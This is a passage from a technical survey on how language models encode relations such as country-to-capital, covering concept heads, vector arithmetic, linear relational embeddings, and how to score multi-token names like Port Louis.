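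A high score on this test can be misleading for arithmetic. Averaging and cleaning both made a name's relations to other names harder to decode (see the next section). The average restores the spelling of the earlier tokens, but a country's spelling has little to do with its capital. The last-token state is therefore the better default for a relation test, and the average is a useful comparison.

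### The Entity Lens of Morand and colleagues

Once trained, the prompt vectors can be applied to the hidden state at any token, even one outside a name. Morand and colleagues call this use the Entity Lens. It extends the logit lens, which can show only single tokens, to whole names.

They applied the lens to Phi-2 on the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", it gave "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it gave "Eiffel Tower" at the last layer, although neither Paris nor the tower appears in the phrase.

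The lens outputs a single name, without the ranked list of alternatives that the logit lens provides. It also tends to output a name even when the vector doesn't represent one. At the embedding layer, where the vector for "The" contains only that word, the lens gave "U.S. News & World Report". A name in its output is therefore weak evidence unless a researcher has checked what the lens gives for unrelated vectors.

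### Attention heads that copy whole words

A matrix fitted to one task can learn that task's shortcuts. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht and colleagues avoided fitting by building their matrix from attention heads that copy word meanings.

These heads are a type of induction head, an attention head that helps a model repeat something from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "I hear the cardinals" and later "I hear the", and the tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". A token induction head at the second "the" attends to "card" and raises the probability of that token. A concept induction head attends to "inals", where the model has combined the two tokens into a representation of the whole word, and copies that representation.

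Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for concept heads with this experiment:

1. Write a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token name with tokens $c_1,c_2,\dots$, and then repeat the random tokens, so that the name should come next.
2. Make a second text with a different first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Record one head's output at the last random token in the first text, and insert it at the same place in the second.
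4. Measure how much this raises the probability of $c_2$ one position later, after the text has already supplied $c_1$.

A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of $c_1$ but not of $c_2$. The score of head $k$ is the average increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 names:

$$\text{score}(k)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left[P_{\text{with }k}(c_2)-P_{\text{without}}(c_2)\right]$$

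For token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the very next token.

The two rankings had few heads in common near the top. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of Llama-2-7B's top concept heads with their average values, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. When they did the same to the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word.

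Another experiment suggests that the concept heads carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". According to the slides of a talk by Feucht (2026), *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, this worked almost 40% of the time with the top 80 heads, close to the model's normal accuracy on that translation. The effect was strongest at about 80 heads. The later work on arithmetic also used 80, which counts in its favour because nobody chose that number to get good results on capitals.

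However, the ranking is based on small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of $c_2$ by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the second strongest. The model has 1,024 heads, and the difference between the 80th and the 81st is unlikely to mean much.

### Turning the heads into a matrix

An attention head decides which positions to read, and then reads them through a value matrix $V$ and writes the result through an output matrix $O$. If a head puts all its attention on one token with hidden state $x$, it adds $OVx$ to the current position (ignoring normalisation). Feucht and colleagues summed these products over the set $C_{80}$ of the top 80 concept heads:

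$$L=\sum_{k\in C_{80}}O_kV_k$$

They call $L$ a concept lens. The heads come from several layers, so most of them would never read the state $x$ that $L$ is applied to. The main justification for summing them anyway is that such sums have worked before, perhaps because the middle layers represent information in similar ways.

On the web page for their paper on induction heads, Feucht, Todd and colleagues show what the matrix extracts. They multiplied the state at "inals" by $L$ and read the result with the logit lens. The top tokens were related to sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on which sense of "cardinals" the sentence used.

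Because $L$ is linear, it doesn't matter whether we transform the vectors before or after the arithmetic:

$$La-Lb+Lb'=L(a-b+b')$$

An exact parallelogram among the raw states therefore stays exact. What $L$ changes is how much each direction counts towards similarity:

$$\cos(Lx,Ly)=\frac{x^{\top}L^{\top}L\,y}{\lVert Lx\rVert\,\lVert Ly\rVert}$$

A hidden state for "Athens" also encodes that the word begins with A and has six letters. These features differ between capitals for reasons unrelated to their countries, and they can push the result away from "Beijing". If $L$ shrinks the directions that encode these features, the right answer may become the nearest one. Park, Choe and Veitch's causal inner product reweights directions in the output table in a similar way, but computes the weights from the variation among tokens.

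### What the arithmetic achieved

For the parallelogram test on capitals, Feucht and colleagues put "She travelled to" before every country and every capital, took the last-token state at a chosen layer, and multiplied it by $L$. They tested every combination of two pairs and counted an answer correct if the right capital was nearest among all the words in the task.

Any component that a constant prefix adds equally to every state cancels in $a-b$. The prefix also indicates what kind of word follows. This helps with names like the real, Brazil's currency, which looks like an ordinary adjective on its own. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without a prefix, though accuracy on well-known capitals was slightly higher. Some names are ambiguous even with a prefix, since "travel to Georgia" can refer to the country or the U.S. state.

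On capitals, the concept lens scored 80%, against 47% for the raw states. The model also scored 80% when it answered the same questions after five worked examples, but the two tasks aren't equally hard, because the prompted model had to pick its answer from its whole vocabulary. A matrix that summed all the attention heads did worse than the concept lens on capitals and family words, so the gain comes partly from the choice of heads.

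The matrix built from token induction heads was better for changes in spelling. On pairs like *code* and *coding*, it reached about 80%, compared with about 30% for the raw states. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but third-person verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the token-head matrix. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix did better than the sum of all heads.

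$L$ has full rank, so it doesn't project onto a subspace, although Feucht and colleagues had expected the concept heads to pick out a small subspace for meaning. The rank is full because there are 80 heads. Each product $O_kV_k$ has a rank of at most 128, but together they can easily span all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state.

They then kept only the $r$ largest singular values of $L$ (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) and set the others to zero. Accuracy held up with $r$ as low as 256, a sixteenth of the dimensions. In the 2026 talk, Feucht acknowledged that lowering the rank didn't improve the results, although one would expect an improvement if the discarded directions held only noise.

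The result for rank 256 also doesn't show that these 256 directions are special. That would require comparing them with 256 random ones, because a random projection onto 256 dimensions typically changes a cosine by no more than about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, which is often too little to change the nearest word in a short list.

### What the 80% can and cannot show

This test is stricter than the original word2vec test in one respect, because the input words remain among the candidates. Fournier and colleagues showed that "Beijing" can then rank above "China" only if the cosine between the two offsets exceeds roughly 0.5, which rarely happened with word2vec's vectors. With the concept lens, the cosine seems to be high enough for most capitals. This requirement probably explains many of the errors on tasks like present participles, where the nearest word was often one of the inputs.

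The test is also easier because the list of candidates contains only the countries and capitals in the task, so Beijing is the only Chinese city on it. An offset that meant "a city in this country" would score as well as one that meant "the capital of this country". Adding Shanghai, Auckland and Istanbul to the list would distinguish the two meanings.

The results also don't show whether the method works for multi-token names. Feucht and colleagues chose the last-token state so they could include such names, but they didn't report accuracy by number of tokens. The 80% could combine a very high score on single-token names like France and Poland with a low score on names that Llama-2 splits. One of their two sources of capitals was the 2013 word2vec test set, which has no names with spaces, such as New Zealand.

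The closest thing to a breakdown by length is in Feucht and colleagues' earlier work on induction heads. They repeated the head-disabling experiment with words of one, two and three tokens, and the contrast between translation and exact copying was clearer for two and three tokens than for one. This gives some reason to expect the concept heads to handle names split into several tokens well, but the experiment involved no vector arithmetic.

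All the arithmetic was done on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and the code that Feucht and colleagues published covers only that model. They also found concept heads in Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia, though, disabling the token heads damaged translation too, so the two kinds of head were less distinct. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia was trained on far less text than the others. A matrix built from Pythia's concept heads might therefore separate meaning from spelling less well.

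Newer models show simpler constant offsets. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the hidden state at the full stop as a vector for the sentence. They modelled each vector as a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a word with its grammatical role. This explained more than 60% of the variance in all three models. In such a sum, replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject always adds the same vector.

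They, too, kept the inputs among the candidates when testing analogies between sentences. Their result supports using one state to represent a longer piece of text, but their offsets come from making the same replacement in different sentences. The pairs Greece–Athens and China–Beijing have no words in common, so a constant offset from country to capital requires regularity in the word vectors themselves.

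#### A relation that runs both ways

Some relations can't be a constant offset at all. Feucht and colleagues didn't expect good results on opposites, because each word in a pair is the opposite of the other. If a single vector turned every word into its opposite, then

$$\text{possible}-\text{impossible}=\text{impossible}-\text{possible}$$

and the two words would need to have the same vector.

The argument is correct for "opposite of" when it's treated as a relation that runs in both directions. It doesn't fully explain a low score on a list in which every pair runs the same way, as in the paper's example of *likely* and *unlikely*, because an offset that meant "add a negative prefix" could be the same for all of those pairs. The argument doesn't apply to capitals, since "capital of" runs only from the city to the country, as with Warsaw and Poland.

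### A recipe for multi-token names

A researcher can start with all countries and record how many tokens each country and capital has in the model's tokenizer and how often each name occurs in a large body of text. Pairs like Mexico and Mexico City belong in a separate group, because the capital can match the country through shared tokens alone.

Split the countries at random into a tuning half and a test half, and use the tuning half to choose these settings:

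| Setting | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Prefix | none, "She travelled to", and two others that suit both countries and cities |
| Layer | from where the model has joined the longest names to at least the middle |
| Pooling | last token, average over the name |
| Transformation | none, concept heads, token heads, all heads |
| Number of heads | 20, 40, 80, 160 |
| Rank of the matrix | 64, 256, 1,024, full |

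Testing a wide range of layers is better than guessing which one to use. When Morand and colleagues switched off individual attention or feed-forward blocks in Phi-2, only those in the first layer had much effect on a name's final vector, so they found no single layer at which the vector was complete.

Four prefixes, twenty layers, two kinds of pooling and four transformations give 640 combinations, and the best one's score on the countries used to choose it will overstate how well it works. The raw states should be tested at their own best prefix and layer, or the comparison with transformed states will favour the transformation.

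The next step is to run the chosen settings once on the test half. Fifty pairs produce 2,450 questions, but one badly represented country affects the answers to many of them, so the margin of error should come from resampling countries, not questions. With about 97 countries in the test half, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, even if the countries are independent.

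The following controls address the weaknesses above:

- Keep the input words among the candidates, and add at least one other large city for each country. Also report the score on a list that contains only capitals.
- Replace the first country with a wrong one. If Athens - Portugal + China gives Beijing as often as Athens - Greece + China does, the offset supplies only a general step from countries to cities.
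- Build a matrix from 80 randomly chosen heads in the same layers as the concept heads. If it does as well, the concept heads aren't special.
- When reducing the rank, compare the result with a random projection onto the same number of dimensions.

The last step is to report accuracy separately for the four combinations of single-token and multi-token countries and capitals. Multi-token names are usually rarer, so a fair comparison uses single-token names of similar frequency. There may be too few such countries for a firm answer. In that case, artificially splitting some single-token names, as Kaplan and colleagues did, shows the effect of the split on the same country.

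## When one offset is not enough: fitting a linear map

An offset adds the same vector to every country's vector. This works only if the capitals are arranged in the vector space much as the countries are, and nothing guarantees that in a network with dozens of layers. The next simplest rule multiplies the country's vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Researchers have found such maps for many relations, including capitals. They usually read the hidden state at the last token of the name, so the method applies to names of several tokens, such as New Zealand, just as it does to France.

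### A case where every offset fails

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. The first encodes which country appeared in the input, and the second determines the model's answer. Poland's state is $(1,0)$ and China's is $(-1,0)$. The unembedding rows are $(0,1)$ for Warsaw and $(0,-1)$ for Beijing.

Adding an offset $(p,q)$ turns Poland's state into $(1+p,\,q)$, which gives Warsaw a score of $q$ and Beijing a score of $-q$. China's state becomes $(-1+p,\,q)$, and the two scores are exactly the same. Whatever offset we choose, both countries get the same answer. A quarter turn solves the problem:

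$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Poland now gives Warsaw and China gives Beijing. In general, an offset $b$ gives token $t$ the score $u_t\cdot s+u_t\cdot b$, where $s$ is the country's state and only the first term depends on the country. If $s$ records the capital in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, no offset can make the scores reflect it. A matrix $W$ replaces the first term with $u_t\cdot Ws$, so it can move the information into directions that the unembedding does read. This mismatch is plausible in real models, since Zahedi and colleagues found that the middle layers of a Gemma model don't read a country along its unembedding row.

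A matrix can also map several subjects, such as two cities in Illinois, to the same answer, because it can send the difference between their vectors to zero.

### The linear relational embedding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for such linear maps in language models in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They took the name "linear relational embedding" (LRE) from Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton's 2001 work, which represented relations as matrices.

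Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and let $o$ be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Everything the model does between the two is a complicated function $F$, with $o=F(s)$. The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ is a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Near a known subject $s_i$,

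$$F(s)\approx F(s_i)+J_i\,(s-s_i)$$

This is a good approximation close to $s_i$, but there is no obvious reason for it to work for a different country. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether it does. They averaged over eight example subjects:

$$W=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}J_i,\qquad b=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i)-J_i s_i\right),\qquad \text{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b$$

Each example took its turn as the question, with the other seven in front of it as worked examples.

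The correction factor $\beta$ is needed because models rescale their hidden states between layers and $W$ underestimates how far the output moves from one subject to another, by a factor of about four for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues used one value of $\beta$ per model, 2.25 for GPT-J. That raised the average agreement with the model from 43% at $\beta=1$ to 59%. At $\beta=0$ the map gives the same answer for every subject, and it still agreed with the model 17% of the time.

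$W$ comes from the model's derivatives, not from training on pairs of countries and capitals. This matters when we ask whether such a large matrix could have fitted any set of pairs.

### Faithfulness and the editing test

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the top token of $\text{LRE}(s)$ matches the full model's top token. It measures agreement with the model rather than correctness, although Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the model predicted correctly. They compared only the first token of each answer.

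A faithful map could still describe something the model doesn't use, so they added a test that edits the model as it runs. To make it answer "Beijing" for Poland, take the final states $o$ and $o'$ from its runs on Poland and China, and work backwards through the map:

$$\Delta s=W^{\dagger}(o'-o)$$

The next step is to add $\Delta s$ to Poland's state and let the model finish. The edit succeeds if "Beijing" becomes the top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions $W$ stretches most (68 of 4,096 for capitals). A full inverse would greatly magnify the directions that $W$ shrinks almost to zero, which are mostly noise.

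### Results on 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, and tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. In 48% of the relations, they found maps that recovered the answer for most subjects. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
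| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The relations ranked in a similar order for the other two models (correlations with GPT-J of 0.85 and 0.71).

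Capitals are again among the easiest relations, but the evidence is thin because the list has only 24 countries. Eight are used to fit the linear map, which leaves 16 for testing. A faithfulness of 0.88, averaged over 24 random choices of the eight, therefore corresponds to about 14 of the 16 test countries. Rewording the question changed little, with faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87 for four phrasings.

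The best layer for capitals was layer 3 of 28. According to the thresholds Busigin and Pinter measured, GPT-J has mostly joined two- and three-token names by then, but not four-token names. Hernandez and colleagues don't break down their results by name length, so the average could hide a weakness on long names.

For some relations, the choice of layer matters a great deal. The map from athletes to their sports worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. The collapse disappeared when the prompt contained only names and sports, without the words "plays the sport of". Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late hidden states stop encoding the athlete and start encoding the next word, which in the short prompt is the sport itself.

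#### What the edit changes

The causality scores are higher than the faithfulness scores for nearly every relation. For currencies, the map reproduces only 58% of the answers, yet edits based on it succeed 98% of the time. The causality scores call for caution because they don't measure whether an edit changed only the intended relation. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as an approximation of the other subject's state. If an edit meant to change Poland's capital brings the state for Poland close to the state for China, the model will answer "Beijing", but it may also answer "yuan" and "Chinese" to other questions about Poland.

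The 0.99 for capitals shows that the map $W$ picks out directions that affect the model's answer. To show that $W$ isolates the capital, one would also have to check that the edited model's answers about Poland's currency and language are unchanged.

#### Reading the capital where the answer is wrong

Hernandez and colleagues also applied their maps to prompts that push the model towards a false answer. One kind of prompt states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asks for a completion. Over 11,891 such prompts on various relations, GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%. The subject's state evidently still encodes the true answer when the model fails to output it. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which early layers add facts about the subject to its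 state before the model selects one.

### How the plain offset did

One of the baselines in this study is the nearest thing to a word2vec offset. The translation baseline adds a constant to the subject's state:

$$\text{Translation}(s)=s+b,\qquad b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(o_i-s_i\right)$$

It was less faithful than the LRE for factual, commonsense, linguistic and social-bias relations. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that both the matrix and the constant are needed.

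The offset baseline's weak result doesn't contradict Feucht and colleagues, whose offsets scored 80% on capitals when both vectors came from the same layer and passed through the same matrix. In word2vec, Poland and Warsaw are also rows of the same table. Here, $s$ comes from a middle layer and $o$ from the last one, so the offset must convert the country into its capital and also account for every change in encoding between the two layers. In the two-dimensional example, the offset failed because of the change in encoding.

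*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) separated the matrix from the constant, using BATS relations and GPT-J's hidden states.

| Map | 14 relations between word forms | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix only ($Ws$) | 90% | 40% |
| Matrix and constant ($\beta Ws+b$) | 95% | 61% |

Purely additive maps failed on word forms but did better on relations where the constant made a large difference. For the colours of things, tested in several languages on Llama-7b, the matrix alone scored 19%, an additive map 45% and the full LRE 70%.

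Offsets in GPT-2's token table had the opposite ranking, with word forms more regular than facts. Both results can be right, because one comes from comparing rows of a single table and the other from comparing different layers. We also can't easily conclude from the 90% that word forms need no added vector. Hidden states usually share a large component, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the same vector for every subject, so $W$ can supply a constant without a separate added vector.

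Judging by the general figures, the constant seems to matter for capitals, since facts about the world are in the group that rose from 40% to 61%.

### Which part of the map means "capital"

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the linear map for capitals in OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. It uses 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia, Turkey and New Zealand. The model correctly named both the capital and the largest city for all 22.

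They split the map into the constant and the term that depends on the country, $\beta Ws$. Then they combined the constant for one relation with country terms from elsewhere:

| Source of the country term | Capitals right | Largest cities right |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| The other city relation | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| A prompt about currency | 6 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| None (constant only) | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

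The largest-city matrix still produced 12 capitals when combined with the constant for capitals. The difference between "capital" and "largest city" thus seems to lie mostly in a vector that is the same for every country. This vector resembles a word2vec offset, except that it is added to the final state after a matrix has brought out the country's cities. The matrices are not fully interchangeable, since the largest-city constant gave a third fewer correct answers with the capital matrix than with its own. The vector $o$ in GPT-2 Medium similarly made capitals in general more likely, while the hidden state supplied the particular country.

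The first row of the table also shows that the relation is not close to linear, since the map missed ten capitals that the model knew. It gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries on the original list but only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. Its wrong answers included the country's own name (Kazakhstan, Vietnam) and famous cities associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco or Geneva for Switzerland.

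*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, by Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), gives a broader reason to doubt that each matrix encodes its own relation. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. For example, the map from a dish to its country and the map from a capital city to its country both seem to extract "country of", whatever the subject is. Some overlaps were superficial, such as the map for a word's first letter also working for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

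Christ and colleagues used this redundancy to compress the collection. Separate matrices for 47 relations in GPT-J take about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million matched the true answers better than separate matrices built from eight examples each. A good map for capitals may therefore be a good map for "cities of this country", and only a test like the one with Australia and Turkey can distinguish the two.

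### Why some relations work

Faithfulness varies widely between relations in OLMo-3-7B, as it does in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues report 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The capitals figure is 21 out of 24 countries, and those 24 include the ones used as worked examples or to build the map.

#### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

They then asked whether one could predict these scores without mentioning the relation. Their tool, here called the type-specific Jacobian lens, puts an entity into the prompt "{} is known for" and multiplies its hidden state by an average Jacobian. The Jacobians come from other entities of the same type, such as other countries. For an entity with state $s_e$ and reference entities with states $s_i$, the contrastive version is

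$$\text{lens}(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i\,(s_e-s_i)$$

The unembedding turns the result into a ranking of tokens. The lens receives no question about capitals and no examples of them.

If a relation's answers rank high in this list, its LRE tends to be faithful. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.7355. Typically, a country's capital ranked about seventh in the whole vocabulary, a person's father about 5,000th, and a country's currency about 31,000th. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a map succeeds largely because the subject's state already makes the answer prominent.

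For capitals, this means that a successful map may say more about how strongly "Poland" evokes "Warsaw" than about any special treatment of the relation. It remains a correlation, though, and several details weaken it:

- Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation on the same subjects that they then scored. They caution that the faithfulness figures are therefore in-sample and don't establish how the maps perform on a separate test set.
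- Two relations with years as answers at first scored a perfect 1.0 because the map and the model both produced a bare space. The correction was justified, but without it the correlation would have been 0.416, so it depends heavily on a few relations.
- On six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For Qwen3 8B, the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better (0.79 against 0.66).
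- The wording of the neutral prompt matters. Adding a line break at the start raised the correlation for Qwen3 8B from 0.34 to 0.66.

The lens also fails when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. A map can score well on a relation with two or three possible answers even if none of them is prominent, and it can fail at naming a person's father or mother, where nearly every answer is different.

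#### How often the two names occur together

Another possible explanation is frequency in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data of three models. They fitted a separate map for each of 25 factual relations. For the two OLMo models, they repeated this at eight points during training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

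The average number of joint occurrences correlated at 0.82 with the causality score. The frequency of the subjects alone correlated at 0.66 and that of the objects alone at 0.59. Above a certain average count, nearly all relations had a causality score over 0.9:

| Model | Joint occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

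The threshold was the same early and late in training, so the number of joint mentions seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. Larger models might need fewer mentions, but three models are too few to be sure.

Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a model that often predicts the same token, as early checkpoints do, is easy to imitate. The choice of metric affects the result. Rohweder and colleagues compared similar counts with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B and found a correlation of only 0.46 for joint occurrences, compared with 0.57 for the objects alone. They also counted whole documents and used a rank correlation, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

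The thresholds are averages over a relation, so one can't apply them to a single country. A list dominated by France and Japan could have a high average while Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou fall far below it. One would expect the drop from 7 out of 9 to 5 out of 13 in the test with rarer countries if frequency also mattered for each fact. Multi-token names are usually rarer, so a map built from well-known countries may fail on them just because they are rare.

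### A theory of linear recall

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain why a linear map per relation might exist at all. In their construction, a subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes the answer:

$$s=\left(a_{\text{capital}},\;a_{\text{currency}},\;a_{\text{language}},\dots\right)$$

A small feed-forward network receives the relation from the question, keeps the matching block and drops the rest. For any fixed relation, this is multiplication by a matrix. A one-layer transformer can provably store the facts about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations this way with vectors whose length grows only as $R\log N$, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length.

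They trained such models on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects, and the models learned this structure without being instructed to. A linear map recovered each answer from the subject's vector. They also ran the check missing from the editing test on capitals. When they edited the answer to one relation, the model's answer changed accordingly, and its answers to the other relations mostly stayed the same. They then froze the network, invented new facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors. The network answered many of the new questions correctly, so it had learned to select an answer and hadn't just memorised the old facts.

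Pretrained models are harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them to predict the unembedding row of the answer's first token from the state at the subject's last token. For subjects the probes hadn't seen, in a set of facts from Wikipedia, the right token ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

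Their categories for this experiment were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, so it didn't measure capitals directly. They acknowledge that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The theory also treats all relations alike, and by itself it doesn't explain why the maps for capitals work so much better than those for fathers.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test of linearity than getting the top token right. It requires a linear classifier on the subject's state to reproduce the model's probabilities over a chosen set of answers. According to Rohweder and colleagues, this kind of linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. So although the results for capitals were stable across four phrasings, the probabilities may not be.

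### A map that produces whole names

Morand and colleagues trained a map from landmarks to countries and scored complete names. Most landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower, span several tokens. They trained a matrix and a constant on 50 examples, to bring each landmark's vector as close as possible to its country's:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert Wz_{s_i}+b-z_{o_i}\rVert^2$$

Here $z_{s_i}$ and $z_{o_i}$ are hidden states of the two names. A learned prompt vector then made the model write out the country from the result, and the full country name was correct for 74% of the test landmarks.

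Hernandez and colleagues got only 36% on this relation with GPT-J. The models and the scoring differ, but the gap suggests that a weak LRE doesn't rule out a good linear map. The LRE gets its matrix by averaging eight Jacobians, and training a matrix on more examples may produce a better one.

These results come from last-token states. Averaging over a name's tokens or "cleaning" its vector made the map worse, even though both had made the names easier to write out.

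The 74% doesn't carry over directly to capitals. Many landmarks share a country, so the map can learn the answer "France" from the Louvre and use it for the Eiffel Tower. With capitals, the correct answer for each test country never appears as an answer in the map's training examples.

### The cost of a flexible map

In a model like GPT-J, an offset has 4,096 numbers and a full matrix has nearly 17 million. If the states of $N$ countries are linearly independent, which is likely when $N$ is far below 4,096, some matrix sends each of them exactly to any chosen target. For the 193 members of the United Nations, a matrix could fit wrong pairs, such as France with Ottawa and Canada with Paris, as exactly as the correct ones. A good score on the training pairs is therefore no evidence of a relation, and the matrix has to be tested on countries left out of training.

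Capitals are a better test than many other relations because always giving the same capital is right for only one country in 24. In many other relations, always giving the most common answer works much better. When Christ and colleagues tested their compressed maps on new subjects from 79 relations, the average accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer, and the maps did worse than that baseline in 22 relations. A faithfulness of 0.98 for the typical gender of an occupation is less impressive than 0.88 for capitals because gender has only two possible answers.

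The same property makes capitals hard to learn from examples. The standard least-squares solution can only output weighted combinations of its training answers, so with eight countries it has to approximate Warsaw from eight other capitals. This is probably part of why ordinary regression did worse than the LRE in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison. The LRE's directions come from the model's Jacobian, so it can produce a capital that wasn't among the eight.

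A sensible compromise for a trained map is to keep the offset and add a small correction:

$$\hat a=s+b+ABs$$

where $s$ is the country's state, $\hat a$ is the prediction for its capital's state at the same layer, $B$ reduces $s$ to $r$ numbers and $A$ expands these again. With $r=0$, this is exactly the word2vec offset. Each further step adds 8,192 numbers in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If accuracy on new countries stops improving at $r=0$, one offset was enough. If it keeps rising, while the same procedure trained on shuffled pairs stays at chance, the relation needs a matrix, and the value of $r$ where the curve flattens gives a rough idea of how large a one.

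## Reading and scoring answers of several tokens

An offset or a fitted map produces a vector, which a researcher must then decode into the name of a capital. The unembedding has a row for "Warsaw" but none for Port Louis, the capital of Mauritius. Even a vector that encodes the right capital may therefore decode to only part of its name, and a lenient scoring rule may accept that part as the whole name.

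### Five capitals that begin with "Port"

Port Louis shares its first word with Port Moresby (Papua New Guinea), Port Vila (Vanuatu), Port of Spain (Trinidad and Tobago) and Port-au-Prince (Haiti). Before using these names in a test, a researcher should tokenize all five with the model's tokenizer, each with its leading space, and compare the first tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer never merges across a space, so the four names written as separate words must begin with the same token. Port-au-Prince also begins with that token if the tokenizer splits words at hyphens. Benin's capital, Porto-Novo, does so only if the tokenizer splits "Porto" after the "t". The rest of this example assumes that the first five names share the token "Port" and that Porto-Novo doesn't.

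Suppose a method produces the state $h$ for Port Louis and $h'$ for Port Moresby. The unembedding gives "Port" the scores $u_{\text{Port}}\cdot h$ and $u_{\text{Port}}\cdot h'$. These are equal whenever $h-h'$ is orthogonal to $u_{\text{Port}}$, however clearly the two states differ in other directions. Looking further down the ranking for "Louis" may not help, because the model predicts one token at a time and "Louis" doesn't need a high score until "Port" is in the text.

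A method that outputs "Port" for all five countries and encodes nothing else gets five out of five under first-token scoring, although it doesn't distinguish Mauritius from Haiti. It gets zero if the researcher requires the complete name. A shuffled-pair control within the group would expose the problem, because first-token scoring also counts Mauritius matched with Port Moresby as correct.

Across all 193 members of the United Nations, this trick would add at most 2.6 percentage points. But a single-token filter excludes the five countries, so the error falls on names that a test of multi-token capitals is meant to cover.

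### Scoring the whole name

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts the model's written answer as correct only if every token is right. This rule rejects harmless variants, such as "Port-of-Spain" for "Port of Spain", unless the researcher lists them in advance. It also doesn't rank other possible answers.

A second rule scores every candidate by the probability that the model would write it in full. For a name with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, this means adding up the log probabilities:

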